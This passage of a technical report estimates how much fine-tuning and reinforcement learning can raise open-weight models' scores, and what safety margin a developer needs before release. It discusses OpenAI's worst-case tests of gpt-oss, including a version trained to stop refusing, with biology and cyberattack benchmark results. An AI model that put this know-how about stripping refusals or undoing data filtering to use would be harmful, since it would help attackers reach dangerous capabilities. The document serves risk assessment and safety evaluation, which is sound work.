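The laws also come from small or old models. Zhang and colleagues' largest model had 16 billion parameters, and the other teams used models with 7 billion or fewer. Kimi K2.5, which Cursor fine-tuned for code, has about a trillion. None of the experiments started from a model already trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length, as the strongest current models have been, and none fit a law to fine-tuning by reinforcement learning.

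## Reinforcement learning on weak and strong bases

The scaling laws for fine-tuning describe training on text written by others. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce the successes it learns from. A weak base model may never produce any, and a very strong one makes few mistakes to correct. On a fixed set of problems, headroom should therefore rise and then fall as the base model improves.

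### Why a group of answers has to be mixed

Many teams use GRPO, the method DeepSeek introduced with DeepSeekMath. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each one a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. How strongly training pushes the model towards or away from answer *i* depends on its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

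If all the answers are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and the problem teaches the model nothing. When the model succeeds at a rate *p* and writes *G* answers, the chance of a mixed group is

$$P_{\text{mixed}} = 1 - (1-p)^G - p^G$$

With 16 answers per group and a success rate of 0.1%, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%, so about 1.6% of groups are mixed. The share of mixed groups rises to 81% at a success rate of 10%, then falls to 15% at 99%.

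The gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights, shows the same pattern. Let *g₊* be the average change in the weights that would make a correct answer more likely, and *g₋* the same for a wrong answer. Probabilities must add up to one, so *p g₊* + (1−*p*) *g₋* = 0. The gradient of the success rate is *p g₊*, which we can rewrite as

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g_+ - g_-)$$

The factor *p*(1−*p*) is largest at a 50% success rate and close to zero near 0% and 100%. It is half the chance that a group of two answers is mixed, with one right and one wrong. Larger groups are likely to be mixed over a wider range of success rates.

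A simple model shows what this could do to headroom. Suppose the difference between *g₊* and *g₋* keeps the same length throughout training. The log-odds of success then rise at a speed proportional to *p*(1−*p*):

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c\,p(1-p)$$

The table gives every base the same arbitrary training budget, *ct* = 20.

| Success before (%) | Mixed groups of 16 (%) | Success after (%) | Points | Log-odds |
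|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.102 | +0.002 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 15 | 1.24 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| 10 | 81 | 80.5 | +70.5 | +3.62 |
| 50 | 99.997 | 93.6 | +43.6 | +2.69 |
| 90 | 81 | 96.4 | +6.4 | +1.09 |
| 99 | 15 | 99.16 | +0.16 | +0.18 |

Headroom peaks in the middle whether we measure it in points or in log-odds. The real curve is probably less extreme. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which replaces *p*(1−*p*) with its square root and so helps the weakest and strongest bases. A bigger budget moves the peak towards weaker bases. A team can also sample more answers, though at a success rate of 0.1% it would need almost 700 per problem for an even chance of one success. FutureHouse avoided this problem with ether0 by starting with supervised training.

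The success rate here is for one model on one problem, and an average score can hide it. A base that scores 10% because it always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest gets no mixed groups. The fall at high success rates applies to a fixed problem set. Developers with a strong base can postpone it by switching to harder problems, which brings success rates back to the middle, for as long as they can find such problems with checkable answers.

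*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) identifies another risk for weak bases by analysing a simplified model that has to choose the right operation at each step. Training succeeds if the base already picks the right operation often enough. Below that level, wrong reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck can receive as much reward as sound reasoning, and training may reinforce it instead.

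### Pass@k and the dispute over new ability

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. For a problem with success rate *p*,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and a model's score is the average over all the problems. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw *n* answers, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of *k* contains at least one of them:

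$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to test whether training adds ability or only makes existing ability more reliable. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and problems with images, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did much better with one attempt, but the base models usually matched or beat them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

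In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 (%) | Test problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model was almost three times as likely to solve a test problem on one attempt, but it solved fewer of the problems than before when given 256 attempts at each. Training had concentrated its answers on approaches that already worked, and some rare successes had disappeared. The last 300 steps raised the single-attempt success rate (pass@1) by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the test problems. This looks like overfitting to the 2,000 training problems, so the experiment can't show what longer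 training on a larger and more varied set would do.

The claim that base models surpass their trained versions given enough attempts is also slightly too strong. On MATH500, models trained with the study's six reinforcement learning algorithms scored between 96.4% and 97.4% at 256 attempts, a little above the base model's 96.2%, so the base model roughly matched them but did not surpass them.

Lucky guesses are a more serious concern. Answers on AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the AIME problems that the base could sometimes answer without reasoning, and read its solutions to the hardest remaining ones. They could clearly judge the solutions to six problems that the base rarely solved, and five of these had at least one solution with sound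 reasoning. The results were similar for code, where guessing is much harder because programs have to pass a set of tests.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of AIME's 30 problems at least once, while its base solved those 19 and four more. Only training on a stronger model's solutions clearly improved results at every number of attempts. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output beat its base throughout, and Wang and Heckel found a similar lead that lasted as the number of attempts grew.

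### Longer training and earlier bases

In contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand what a model can solve. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 trained models, including a later model, ProRL v2, with their bases. The bases ranged from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all had already learned to reason at length. Each model wrote eight answers per problem within a fixed number of tokens.

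Yang divides the change in pass@1 into finishing more answers within the token limit, getting more of the finished answers right, and "reach". Reach is the trained model's success on problems where the base finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the base's success on problems that the trained model always got wrong. It added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. Using only eight attempts probably exaggerates even that, since a model with a 10% success rate fails eight times in a row 43% of the time. Of 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang sampled again or read the solutions. But reach is a net figure, so a model could learn to solve some problems and forget how to solve others without changing it much.

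All of ProRL v2's gain on physics at its training limit came from finishing more often. This kind of gain can disappear when the base model gets more tokens. On problems chosen because the trained models did better with about 4,000 tokens, the base models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80%. On problems chosen the same way at about 8,000 tokens, the base models rose from 38% to 59%, still below the trained models' 65%.

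*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has evidence for both sides. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 29 GSM8K problems wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, then got them right after training. Before training, it could already solve every one of them within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5%. In a separate run that seemed to have stopped improving, 2,000 more steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the researchers ignored answer format. There was evidently headroom left that a shorter run would have missed. But pass@1 could have risen only because the model became more reliable, so the increase doesn't show that it learned to solve new kinds of problem.

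Better evidence that reinforcement learning adds new ability comes from very early bases. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from that run. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, though some runs with other random seeds failed to improve. Pass@32 also rose substantially. When the researchers first trained the model on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that the earlier supervised training, which had already raised pass@32, causes the narrowing that others had blamed on reinforcement learning. These results contradict Yue and colleagues less directly than they seem to, because a base may need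 hundreds of attempts, rather than 32, to catch up.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can take a model beyond its base. The reason may be that practice on easier problems raises the success rate on a hard one enough for the model to start learning from it. By the mixed-group calculation, an increase from 0.1% to 5% raises the share of mixed groups for the hard problem from 1.6% to 56%.

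The two sides may disagree more about definitions than about results. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a base model wrote its own solutions, but the trained model's preferred token was substituted wherever the two models' first choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers more strongly didn't consistently have the same effect. The base model could evidently carry out most of each solution, but there were a few decisions it would seldom have made correctly without help. Whether making those decisions correctly counts as a new ability depends partly on how the term is defined.

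### What many attempts can reveal in advance

If reinforcement learning mainly makes existing successes reliable, a developer can partly estimate the headroom before training by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. This is to be expected, since the base model's pass@16 is the chance that a group of 16 answers contains at least one success.

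But pass@k predicts the size of the gain poorly. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69.1% of the olympiad-level problems within 256 attempts, but its pass@1 after training was only 28.3%. All six algorithms left a gap of around 40 points between the base's pass@256 and the trained model's pass@1. The base's pass@256 was more like a loose upper bound on pass@1 after that training.

If training creates new skill, even that ceiling doesn't hold, because a base could fail every attempt and still learn the task. The same can happen on a long task without any new skill. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base gets each one right half the time. It would complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on the separate steps raises each success rate to 90%, the model completes the whole task 12% of the time. Testing the steps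 separately would have shown that the base could already do each one, but no practical number of attempts at the whole task would have.

The evidence so far suggests that reinforcement learning mainly improves reliability on short mathematics problems, in models of up to about 32 billion parameters. There is much less evidence about agents that work through hundreds of steps. Sampling a base model many times can therefore show that it has headroom, but if every attempt fails, that is weak evidence that it has none, especially on a long task.

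### One recipe on several sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the widest range of model sizes in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, using the same GRPO recipe, and tested them on 500 others. They also fitted a curve to estimate each model's "learnable capacity", the most that such training could add to its score. This is close to headroom as defined with an unlimited budget.

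The table shows the fitted capacity and the score after training. Subtracting the capacity from the score gives a rough estimate of the score before training. This estimate is probably a little too low, because a finite run can't use up all of the capacity, so the gains in log-odds are probably a little too high.

| Base | Learnable capacity (points) | Score after training (%) | Implied score before (%) | Log-odds |
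|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 7.3 | 18.2 | 11 | +0.60 |
| 7B | 18.8 | 33.8 | 15 | +1.06 |
| 14B | 25.2 | 45.0 | 20 | +1.20 |
| 32B | 32.8 | 54.0 | 21 | +1.47 |
| 72B | 30.8 | 60.7 | 30 | +1.29 |

Headroom in points more than quadruples between 3 and 32 billion parameters, then falls by 2 points. The mixed-group argument predicts a rise followed by a fall, but only the rise is well supported. The fall is small, Tan and colleagues fitted the curves to just the first 30% of each run, and they give no margins of error for the capacities. The argument also doesn't explain why the fall would come at an average score of about 30%, unless the model almost always failed many of the remaining problems.

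Their main formula, which relates the test error *L* to the amount of training data *D*, also shows the benefit levelling off with size:

$$L \propto D^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters. For the Qwen bases, one fit gives *K*max = 0.135 and *N*₀ = 11.5 billion. With these values, ten times as much data removes about 1% of the errors for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 11% for 7 billion, 20% for 32 billion and 24% for 72 billion. A similar curve fitted four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In Zhang and colleagues' law for supervised training, by contrast, extra data removes the same share of reducible loss at every model size.

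In a smaller comparison, the larger base also gained more. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares the 7- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 bases with versions that another team had trained by the same method. Averaged over six benchmarks, the two bases scored almost the same on one attempt, at 37.9% and 37.7%. After training, the smaller model scored 51.0% and the larger 54.6%, gains of 0.53 and 0.69 in log-odds. Pass@64 hardly changed at either size, so training seems to have made the models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

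Bansal and colleagues found no such advantage. They pretrained a model with 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens as their smaller one. The larger model scored higher on MATH before and after reinforcement learning, but it improved no more than the smaller one did. Both were weaker than Qwen2.5, which had far more pretraining. An increase in size may help less when the model has seen too little mathematics to succeed on hard problems.

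Answer format may also make small models appear to gain more than they do. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) took models trained on mathematics and rescored their answers to multiple-choice tests in other subjects, using a program that accepted answers outside the required box. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain came from format. Almost none of the gain came from format for one 32-billion-parameter pair, which was trained with a different recipe. Gains that appear to shrink with model size could therefore grow with it once format is corrected for.

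None of these comparisons includes the strongest current models, where the fall should be easiest to see. The evidence from Baichuan-M3, which has a 235-billion-parameter base, is also unclear, because its medical gain depended on the type of test.

Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training fixed and found that using each problem up to 25 times did no noticeable harm, while using each 100 times led to overfitting. A strong base model trained on only a few thousand checkable problems may therefore get most of the gain it would get from a much larger set. However, training on mathematics barely changed scores on code and science, and some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

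### How mid-training data change the later gain

Mid-training is next-token training on selected data between general pretraining and reinforcement learning. It can make a base model more responsive to reinforcement learning. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes a two-stage method for mid-training Llama models. The first stage steadily improves mathematical reasoning. In the second, the researchers lower the learning rate and train separate branches on different data, which produces models that reason in different ways.

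Bansal and colleagues measured how much such data can matter, although they mixed theirs in throughout pretraining. They added 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to the original 50 billion and kept the model at 1 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then raised its MATH score by substantially more than it had raised the score of the original model or the 4-billion-parameter model. They measured each gain from the base's own score, so the better starting point can't account for the difference. Cursor's experiment with Qwen3-Coder had similar but less clear results.

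Bansal and colleagues found that larger groups didn't change the final result. Larger groups also give the model more successes to learn from, so this suggests that the extra data didn't help for that reason alone. Tan and colleagues found that models learned more from each problem with groups of 32 than with smaller groups, so group size may affect a model's learning speed more than its final performance.

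Adding domain data to pretraining can therefore shrink the later gain from continued pretraining, as it did in Qwen2.5, but enlarge the later gain from reinforcement learning, as it did in Bansal and colleagues' small model. A model that knows more mathematics produces enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to reinforce. This second effect probably holds only while success rates are low. If a base already solves most of the practice problems, more data of the same kind would bring it closer to getting nearly every answer in a group right.

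## How large a margin an inability argument needs

An inability argument for an open model has to allow for whatever other people might add to the model after its release. If *s* is the model's measured score on a test of a dangerous skill, *H* the fine-tuning headroom on that test and τ the capability threshold, the argument requires

$$s + H < \tau$$

The inability margin, τ − *s*, therefore has to be larger than the headroom, *H*. Nobody can try every recipe that others might use, so the developer has to use a plausible upper estimate of *H*.

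Suppose the threshold is 75% and fine-tuning always adds 0.81 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.25, as it did for the invented specialist that rose from 40% to 60%. A model measured at 50% would then rise to 69%, still below the threshold, while one measured at 65% would rise to 81%. The stronger model gains fewer points (16, against 19) but crosses the threshold because it started only 10 points below it.

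The highest score that leaves enough room is given by

$$\frac{s_{\max}}{1-s_{\max}} = \frac{\tau}{1-\tau}\,e^{-h}$$

where *h* is the headroom in log-odds. A threshold of 75% means odds of 3, and dividing by 2.25 gives 1.33, or about 57%. The developer in this example therefore needs a margin of about 18 points.

Shrinking headroom wouldn't necessarily make the stronger model safe to release, because headroom has to shrink faster than the base model approaches the threshold. A model at 65% needs a gain of only 0.48 to reach the threshold, so its headroom could be 40% smaller than the weaker model's and still be enough to get there.

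The required margin depends heavily on which past gain a developer uses as a guide. The table keeps the threshold at 75% and draws on some of the gains from earlier sections.

| Example of the gain | Log-odds | Highest safe score (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B on MATH, continued pretraining | 0.22 | 71 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on Labwork Bench | 0.31 | 69 | 6 |
| Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2 on CursorBench | 1.04 | 52 | 23 |
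| PaLM 8B to Minerva on MATH | 2.38 | 22 | 53 |

PaLM 8B started at 1.5%, so its gain is a poor guide for a model that already scores 60%. A better precedent would be a recent base model with a similar starting score, in a field its pretraining covered about equally well. The team that fine-tuned it should also have had at least the resources of the attackers the developer is worried about.

The margin needed, in points, also depends on the threshold. With a headroom of 0.81, a threshold of 50% requires a margin of 19 points, one of 90% requires 10 points, and one of 5% requires fewer than 3. A rule that every model must score at least 10 points below the threshold would be too lax at 50% and impossible to satisfy at 5%.

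The margin must also allow for sampling error. If the test has 100 independent tasks, the standard error is about 5 points near the middle of the scale. To be 95% confident that the true score is below 57%, the developer needs a measured score of about 49% or less.

Developers can reduce the margin they need by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task themselves and testing the result. The margin then has to cover only *R*, the further gain that a better recipe would have produced:

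$$s_{\text{tuned}} + R < \tau$$

This doesn't remove the need for a margin, because a developer's own attempt gives only a lower bound on the headroom.

### How much GPT-4 gained after pretraining

In 2024 METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to estimate how much to allow for later improvements. It tested several versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, answering research questions and running a simple machine learning experiment. The pretrained version succeeded 5% of the time, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had post-trained, succeeded 30% of the time. METR reports the gain as 26 percentage points, presumably from unrounded scores. This gain is about 2.1 in log-odds, and is about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best agent.

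METR then spent considerable effort improving the agent further. It changed the prompts, added better tools and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at every step. Success rose to 38%, a gain of 8 points (0.36 in log-odds) that wasn't statistically significant.

These two gains imply very different margins. With a threshold of 75%, someone who tested only the pretrained model would need a score of 27% or less to allow for OpenAI's gain. Someone who tested the finished model could accept a score of up to 68% and still allow for METR's. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable after competent fine-tuning for agent tasks, but still expected substantial headroom.

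The small second gain is weak evidence for a narrow margin. Each score has a 95% interval of about 6 points either way, so if their errors were independent, the interval for the gain would run from roughly zero to 16 points. METR also had no access to GPT-4's weights and could fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service, which offered supervised training but not reinforcement learning. Most of the 8-point gain came from tools, prompts and extra computation, so that part isn't strictly fine-tuning headroom.

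The 26-point figure may be too high. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model, and it favoured tasks on which agents of this strength were likely to differ. But the tasks weren't specifically dangerous, and OpenAI had presumably put more work into ordinary agent tasks than into dangerous ones, so there could have been more left to gain on dangerous tasks.

Both figures are now mainly of historical interest, since developers have learned to train agents with large-scale reinforcement learning. Kimi K2.5 was already a capable agent when Cursor's training raised its CursorBench score by 25 points. Familiarity with the tools probably helped, but an attacker could also train a model on the tools they intend to use.

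Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed in 2023 improved performance more than a fivefold increase in pretraining compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, improved on some tests by more than a twentyfold increase would have achieved, using about 0.1% of the original training compute.

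To turn these multiples into a margin, we need to know how fast the dangerous skill improves with compute. If every tenfold increase in compute added 1.0 in log-odds, a fivefold gain would add 0.70 and a twentyfold gain 1.30. With the threshold at 75%, the highest safe scores would be 60% and 45%, respectively.

Combining several techniques could add more than any one of them alone. Davidson and colleagues suspect diminishing returns, but they didn't have enough data to estimate a limit. They also note that larger models often gain more from a given technique. Written reasoning helped large models most, for instance, and the smallest versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. A margin estimated on a small model could therefore be too narrow for a larger one.

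There are also reasons to discount the 2023 figures. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does best, and many of the techniques were forms of prompting that a developer can use during testing. Current reasoning models have learned in training to write out their reasoning, so their untuned scores already include the gain from doing so.

### The worst-case tests of gpt-oss

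Before OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it directly measured part of the headroom. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its High capability level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

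The model scores in the table come from a summary of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* on the website Paper Notes. Most of the expert levels come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and they aren't all calculated the same way. The third column is for a version of the model that no longer refuses requests and can search the web.

| Test | Released model (%) | No refusals, with web search (%) | Tuned for biology (%) | o3 (%) | Expert level (%) |
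|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | 0.0 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Practical knowledge from the laboratory | 68.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| ProtocolQA | 26.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The questions in the last two tests are about how to correct errors in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA uses published procedures. Experts wrote the procedures in TroubleshootingBench from their own work so that models couldn't find them online.

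A developer has to separate inability from refusal. The released model scored zero in the first row because it refused every question. It scored 62.5% once the researchers had trained it to stop refusing, before they gave it web search or extra biology training. A developer who counted refusals as failures would have reported the widest possible margin, even though the model could already far outscore the experts on that test.

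Extra training in biology added only 0.3 to 4.6 points, or at most 0.22 in log-odds, over the version that could search the web and didn't refuse. Wallace and colleagues hadn't expected dramatic changes, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning.

The comparison with o3 is closer than the researchers' conclusion suggests. The tuned model was clearly behind o3 on the two tests of laboratory procedures. On practical knowledge, Wallace and colleagues put it one point ahead, but OpenAI's model card gives o3 the higher score. On four of its own tests, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that the tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. The extra biology training slightly lowered the tuned model's score on three of the four.

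In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues found no gain from fine-tuning that they could distinguish from chance. On professional-level hacking challenges, the tuned model scored 3 points below o3. They attribute most of the model's failures to its general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly and giving up too soon. Better general training could fix these problems without any cybersecurity data.

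OpenAI also used five simulated networks to test whether models could carry out a complete attack. None succeeded without hints, but this gives little information about the margin. OpenAI ran 30 trials per test, and 30 failures are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate of almost 10% per attempt. At that rate, someone with twelve attempts would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. A model that scores zero may also be able to complete most of the steps.

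### What margin was left

The margin on TroubleshootingBench looks thin against OpenAI's indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The tuned model scored 10.7 points below it, or 0.50 in log-odds. The benchmark has only 52 questions. If we treat them as a random sample of possible questions, the standard error could be as much as 6 points, which would make the gap less than two standard errors.

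Cursor's second round of training suggests how much a first attempt can be improved. Composer 2.5 was trained from the same base model as Composer 2 and scored about 11 points higher on the same test, a gain of about 0.45 in log-odds. If another team improved on OpenAI's fine-tuning by that much, gpt-oss would reach about 35% on TroubleshootingBench, just below the threshold. It would reach about 38% on ProtocolQA, still far below the consensus expert score of 54%. This is only a rough guide, because coding is easier to practise than laboratory work and Cursor used far more training for the second model. But it shows that OpenAI's result depends on its fine-tuning method having been close to the best available.

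Outsiders can't calculate the margin OpenAI relied on. METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. It counts five of the six as implemented, all except the one to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology before the tests, but it didn't tell METR what they were or how it had chosen them.

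How far o3 is below High therefore matters, but it is only partly known. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, since it beat the experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA. Showing that the tuned gpt-oss is a little weaker than o3 proves that its margin is slightly wider than o3's, which may have been narrow.

OpenAI also considered how much gpt-oss would add to what existing open models could already do. On most biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 came close to gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune these rivals, so the results probably understate the rivals' abilities and overstate how much gpt-oss added.

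A developer needs an absolute margin even if its model is only a small advance over existing ones. If each of five releases added 0.2 in log-odds, a score of 50% would rise to 73%, and each developer could truthfully call its contribution small. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

The comparison with o3 is also already out of date. On World-Class Biology, one of SecureBio's four tests, the tuned gpt-oss scored 47.9% and o3 scored 54.8%. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's later closed model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. Open models have improved too, and the gpt-oss result can't be applied to Kimi K2.5 or K3, which each need their own worst-case test.

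### Whether newer bases need wider margins

One reason to widen margins is that fine-tuning keeps getting cheaper and easier. Fastino's automated agent fine-tuned a model for finance in less than ten hours, and methods that only a few companies could use in 2023 are now widely available. Lower prices let more people get the gains a recipe can already produce, but they don't raise the recipe's limit. If biology training on gpt-oss had truly levelled off, a larger budget for the same recipe would change little. The danger is greater when scores are still rising at the point where the developer stops training.

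The case for a large margin is stronger in fields missing from the base model's pretraining data, where a model can score low and still have a lot of headroom, as Gemma 2 did on drug development. Developers often remove hazardous biology from pretraining data, which lowers the model's score but may leave more to gain from fine-tuning. OpenAI filtered such material out of gpt-oss's data and roughly halved some of its other biology data.

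Wallace and colleagues found some evidence that halving gpt-oss's biology data hadn't created much extra headroom. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in the same way. They suggest that adding more biology text might not help an attacker much in the short term. However, halving the data isn't the same as removing it, and they acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents could help more than their reinforcement learning did. A developer who relies on filtering should test how much restoring those documents helps.

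Margins may also need to widen when a base model starts to succeed occasionally at a task, because reinforcement learning then has some successes to reinforce. A gain of a few points in the base model's score could greatly increase the headroom on a task that still looks far beyond the model. Once the model succeeds regularly, a narrower margin may be enough.

The strongest argument for narrower margins is that general pretraining increasingly includes domain data, as it did with mathematics in Qwen2.5. If the dangerous knowledge is already in the base model, the developer's test will reveal more of what an attacker could get.

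This argument fails where filtering has worked. It also applies mainly to continued pretraining, because extra domain data can increase the later gain from reinforcement learning. A developer therefore can't infer from a small gain in one kind of training that other kinds would add little.

Developers also get much more out of their models before release than they did in 2023. This justifies a smaller allowance for simple improvements such as better prompts, tool use and removing refusals, but not the same reduction for long, expensive training, as Composer 2.5 shows. The allowance should be smallest when the developer has run several strong recipes on the actual dangerous task and they all stopped at about the same score.

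### Margins based on an attacker's budget

A margin in points leaves out who could close it. Developers could instead estimate the smallest budget *B* that would take the model past the threshold:

$$B^{*} = \min\{B : s + H(B) \geq \tau\}$$

The inability argument then becomes a claim that no relevant attacker can spend *B*\*. This fits the threat better, because a margin of 5 points that costs $50 million to close may be safer than a margin of 20 points that costs $5,000. It also explains why a stronger base model can be more dangerous even if its headroom is the same. The stronger model starts closer to the threshold, and a larger model needs far fewer examples to reach a given loss.

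Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with good technical skills, relevant data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but unable to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is large compared with the cost of training the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b in 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. One percent of that, the upper end of the typical fine-tuning costs in Davidson and colleagues' survey, is about $42,000. If fine-tuning at that price could take a model past the threshold, a great many people could do it.

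OpenAI therefore assumes an attacker with a fairly large amount of compute, although Wallace and colleagues don't report how much they used for their own fine-tuning. But their data were more limited, and they describe their training sets as small and incomplete, with no examples of newly discovered software vulnerabilities, for instance. A state or a criminal group might have better data and less compute.

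Attackers may not have to pay for the most expensive training. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from those weights and finish the training on a small budget. Cursor and Google have both shown that companies will spend heavily to specialise an open model for ordinary reasons. For a model with open weights, the assumed attack budget should therefore include what others are likely to spend on versions they publish.

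The margin also tends to shrink over time, because computing gets cheaper, fine-tuning methods improve, and nobody can recall published weights. If the cost of a given improvement fell by half every year, a $4 million attack would cost $500,000 after three years. A developer who sets the margin by budget therefore has to choose how many years it should last.

The margin also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. Someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computers may be able to make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before then. The same score can therefore give a safe margin against attacks on live systems and none against searches of public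 code.

The main difficulty with this approach is estimating *B*\* without spending that much. A developer can fine-tune at several smaller budgets and extrapolate, but loss sometimes falls slowly at first and then much faster as the data grow, so a curve that looks flat at $10,000 may not stay flat at $1 million. Testing up to the assumed attacker's full budget, as OpenAI set out to do, avoids most of this problem but costs much more.

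### Safety margins in rules and company policies

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin has to suit the risk and allow for uncertainty, including gains in capability after the assessment and failure to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. Fine-tuning by others falls naturally under the first of these. The code doesn't set the margin's size in points or as a multiple of compute, so two developers could comply with very different margins.

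Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computation. This limited how far a model could develop between tests. It was not an estimate of how much outsiders could improve a model with published weights, and a fourfold margin would have been too small for most of the techniques in Davidson and colleagues' survey.

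The same policy's pass marks included a margin. Davidson and colleagues report that Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of its attempts, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed half of the tasks. If a task becomes dangerous when a model succeeds half the time, the 10% mark leaves a margin of 2.2 in log-odds, just enough to cover the 2.1 that OpenAI's post-training added to GPT-4. This was a generous margin for a model that had already been through post-training.

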